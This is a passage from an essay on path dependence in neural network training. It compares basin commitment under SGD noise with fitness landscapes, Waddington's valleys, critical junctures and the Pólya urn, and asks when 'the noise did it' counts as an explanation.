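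If peaks are inverted into basins, this is very close to a network settling into a basin under SGD noise. Rice notes that optimality models usually assume an infinite population, which eliminates drift. That idealisation is harmless when there's one peak, but when there are several, the equilibrium model leaves out the drift that determines which peak the population reaches.

Fisher raised a problem with Wright's picture in a 1931 letter to him. He guessed that with n genetic factors, only about one in 2ⁿ of the level points in the landscape would be a true peak, because the ground around a peak has to fall away in every direction. With 20 factors, that's about one in a million. What looks like an isolated peak on a two-dimensional map may have a way up in a direction the map leaves out. Similarly, trained networks that appear to be in separate basins can be connected by curved low-loss paths.

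In the 1950s, the embryologist Conrad Waddington pictured part of an embryo as a ball rolling down a slope that divides into more and more valleys, each leading to a different kind of tissue. A push near a fork can send the ball into another valley, but the same push further down only moves it up the side for a while. This is a good model of commitment, but embryos usually take the right branch because chemical signals direct them there, so the choice has a cause that works in much the same way every time. Waddington's landscape therefore fits the systematic effect of early blurred images better than the accidents of batch order. However, the harm from blur grows smoothly, so it is unclear whether there is a fork at all.

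Waddington's valleys also slope downwards along their whole length, so after a push the ball returns to a path and keeps rolling. This better describes a network whose loss is still falling when training stops.

In political science, a critical juncture is a period in which a country's institutions could have developed in quite different ways. According to Dunning, James Mahoney defines the juncture as contingent and the path that follows as deterministic, which is a direct precedent for the two-stage explanation. Others, including Dan Slater and Erica Simmons, don't make contingency part of the definition and emphasise the earlier conditions that shaped the juncture. A two-stage explanation of network training should also account for earlier conditions, because people choose the warm-up, width and pre-training, and these all affect how easily noise can change the basin.

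The philosopher John Beatty, partly in work with Isabel Carrera, has tried to say exactly when history matters in cases like these. He requires a future that depends on "a particular past that was not bound to happen", as American Scientist's *Replaying Evolution* quotes him. *Historicity and Explanation* (2019) explains the two senses of contingency involved. An event can be contingent in itself, because it might not have happened, and a later event can be contingent *upon* it. A random batch order is contingent in the first sense whenever it occurs, but the basin is contingent upon it only if it occurs before commitment.

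Eric Desjardins distinguishes dependence on initial conditions from path dependence, in which events along the way also affect the outcome. If a ball rolls without noise from one side of a ridge, its final position depends only on where it started. Instability analysis at step 0 tests for path dependence, because the two copies have the same initial weights and differ only in what happens during training.

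### Early history without basins

Path dependence doesn't require basins, as a simple game called the Pólya urn shows. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. We draw a ball at random, put it back, add another of the same colour, and repeat indefinitely.

If the urn has r red balls out of n, the chance of drawing red is r/n. The expected share of red after the next draw is

(r/n) · (r + 1)/(n + 1) + (1 − r/n) · r/(n + 1) = r/n

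The expected share of red balls after any later draw is therefore the same as the share now. At the start it's 1/2. If the first draw is red, two of the three balls are red, and the expected final share rises to 2/3. If we'd started with 50 balls of each colour, one red draw would have raised it only to 51/101, or about 0.505.

The share in any one urn settles down as the balls accumulate, but it can settle at any value between 0 and 1. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every value is equally likely, so the share doesn't tend towards any particular one. Early draws have the most influence only because the urn contains few balls when they happen. After k draws, the remaining variance in the final share is, on average, 2/(k + 2) of its initial value. The first 18 draws therefore remove 90 per cent of the variance on average, even if a million more follow.

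Suppose we perform instability analysis on the urn. Copies made before the first draw will often finish far apart, while copies made after a thousand draws will finish with nearly the same share. Early noise matters much more than late noise, even though the urn has no basins. So finding that siblings become more alike when we split them later isn't enough to show that they commit to a basin. The barrier measurements are important because they show a sharp rise in error between siblings split early, which indicates that those siblings are in separate regions.

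The urn also lacks the convergence that a two-stage explanation requires. If an urn has 600 red balls out of 1,000 and we swap 50 of the red ones for black, the expected final share of red drops from 0.60 to 0.55 and has no tendency to recover. A marble near the bottom of a bowl would return after a small push. Undisturbed copies can agree in both cases, so to tell them apart we need to disturb the system late and see whether the effect fades.

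Training seems to have some of both, since a network behaves like the ball in steep directions and more like the urn in very flat ones. Like the urn, the language models in the branching experiment had no obvious point of commitment, but this doesn't show that they work like one. When they split more than halfway through training, they still had 25 to 38 per cent of the disagreement left, whereas an urn starting with two balls would have almost none.

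### Whether the scheme is too easy to satisfy

One might object that a two-stage explanation fits anything with several stable states, such as a light switch or a coin that lands on one side. Someone pushed the switch far enough, and the spring moved it the rest of the way. If the explanation fits so many things, it might seem to explain very little about neural networks.

The scheme's breadth isn't a fault, because the scheme can still fail for a particular network and property. Fisher's argument also covers a great many species, which is part of its appeal. The scheme fails for LeNet because early noise doesn't change the basin, for ResNet-20's overall accuracy because the basins don't differ enough, and for exact weights because they don't converge. It would also fail for a network that behaved like the urn.

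A more serious version of the objection is that we can always make the scheme fit if we choose what counts as a basin after seeing the results. We could make the basins so small that each contains a single network, with no variation inside it. To prevent this, we have to define the basins by some measurement other than the property we want to explain. Juneja and colleagues did this for the BERT classifiers. They grouped the networks using the loss on ordinary examples and then compared them on misleading ones. But two reasonable measures of the barrier gave clusters that predicted behaviour to different degrees, so anyone repeating the experiment should choose the measure in advance.

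### When "the noise did it" is an explanation

The first stage may also seem to explain nothing. Saying that a network ended in one basin "because of noise" can sound like admitting that we don't know why it did.

How much a cause explains about an event depends on which alternative we compare the event with. Potochnik gives the example of a vervet monkey that runs up a tree after hearing an alarm call. If we ask why it ran up the tree and not under a bush, it was because the call was for a snake and not an eagle. If we ask why it moved at all when it had ignored the previous call, it was because this time the caller was an adult.

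Suppose two siblings ended in different basins. They had the same initial weights, data, architecture and learning rate, and differed only in their noise, so the noise explains the difference. If siblings that split off later from the same run end in the same basin, we can add that the noise before a certain step was responsible. The noise is a much weaker explanation for why the network ended up in a good basin at all, since nearly every run does.

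Even for the two siblings, we don't know which part of the noise mattered or how. We could train new copies on the first j batches from one run and the remaining batches from the other, and look for the value of j at which the final basin changes. If it changed cleanly from one sibling's basin to the other's, we would have found something like a turning point. But early training is so sensitive that many of these hybrid runs might end in a third or fourth basin. In that case, no single event would explain why a run reached its basin, and the full explanation would be little more than a record of the batches it received.
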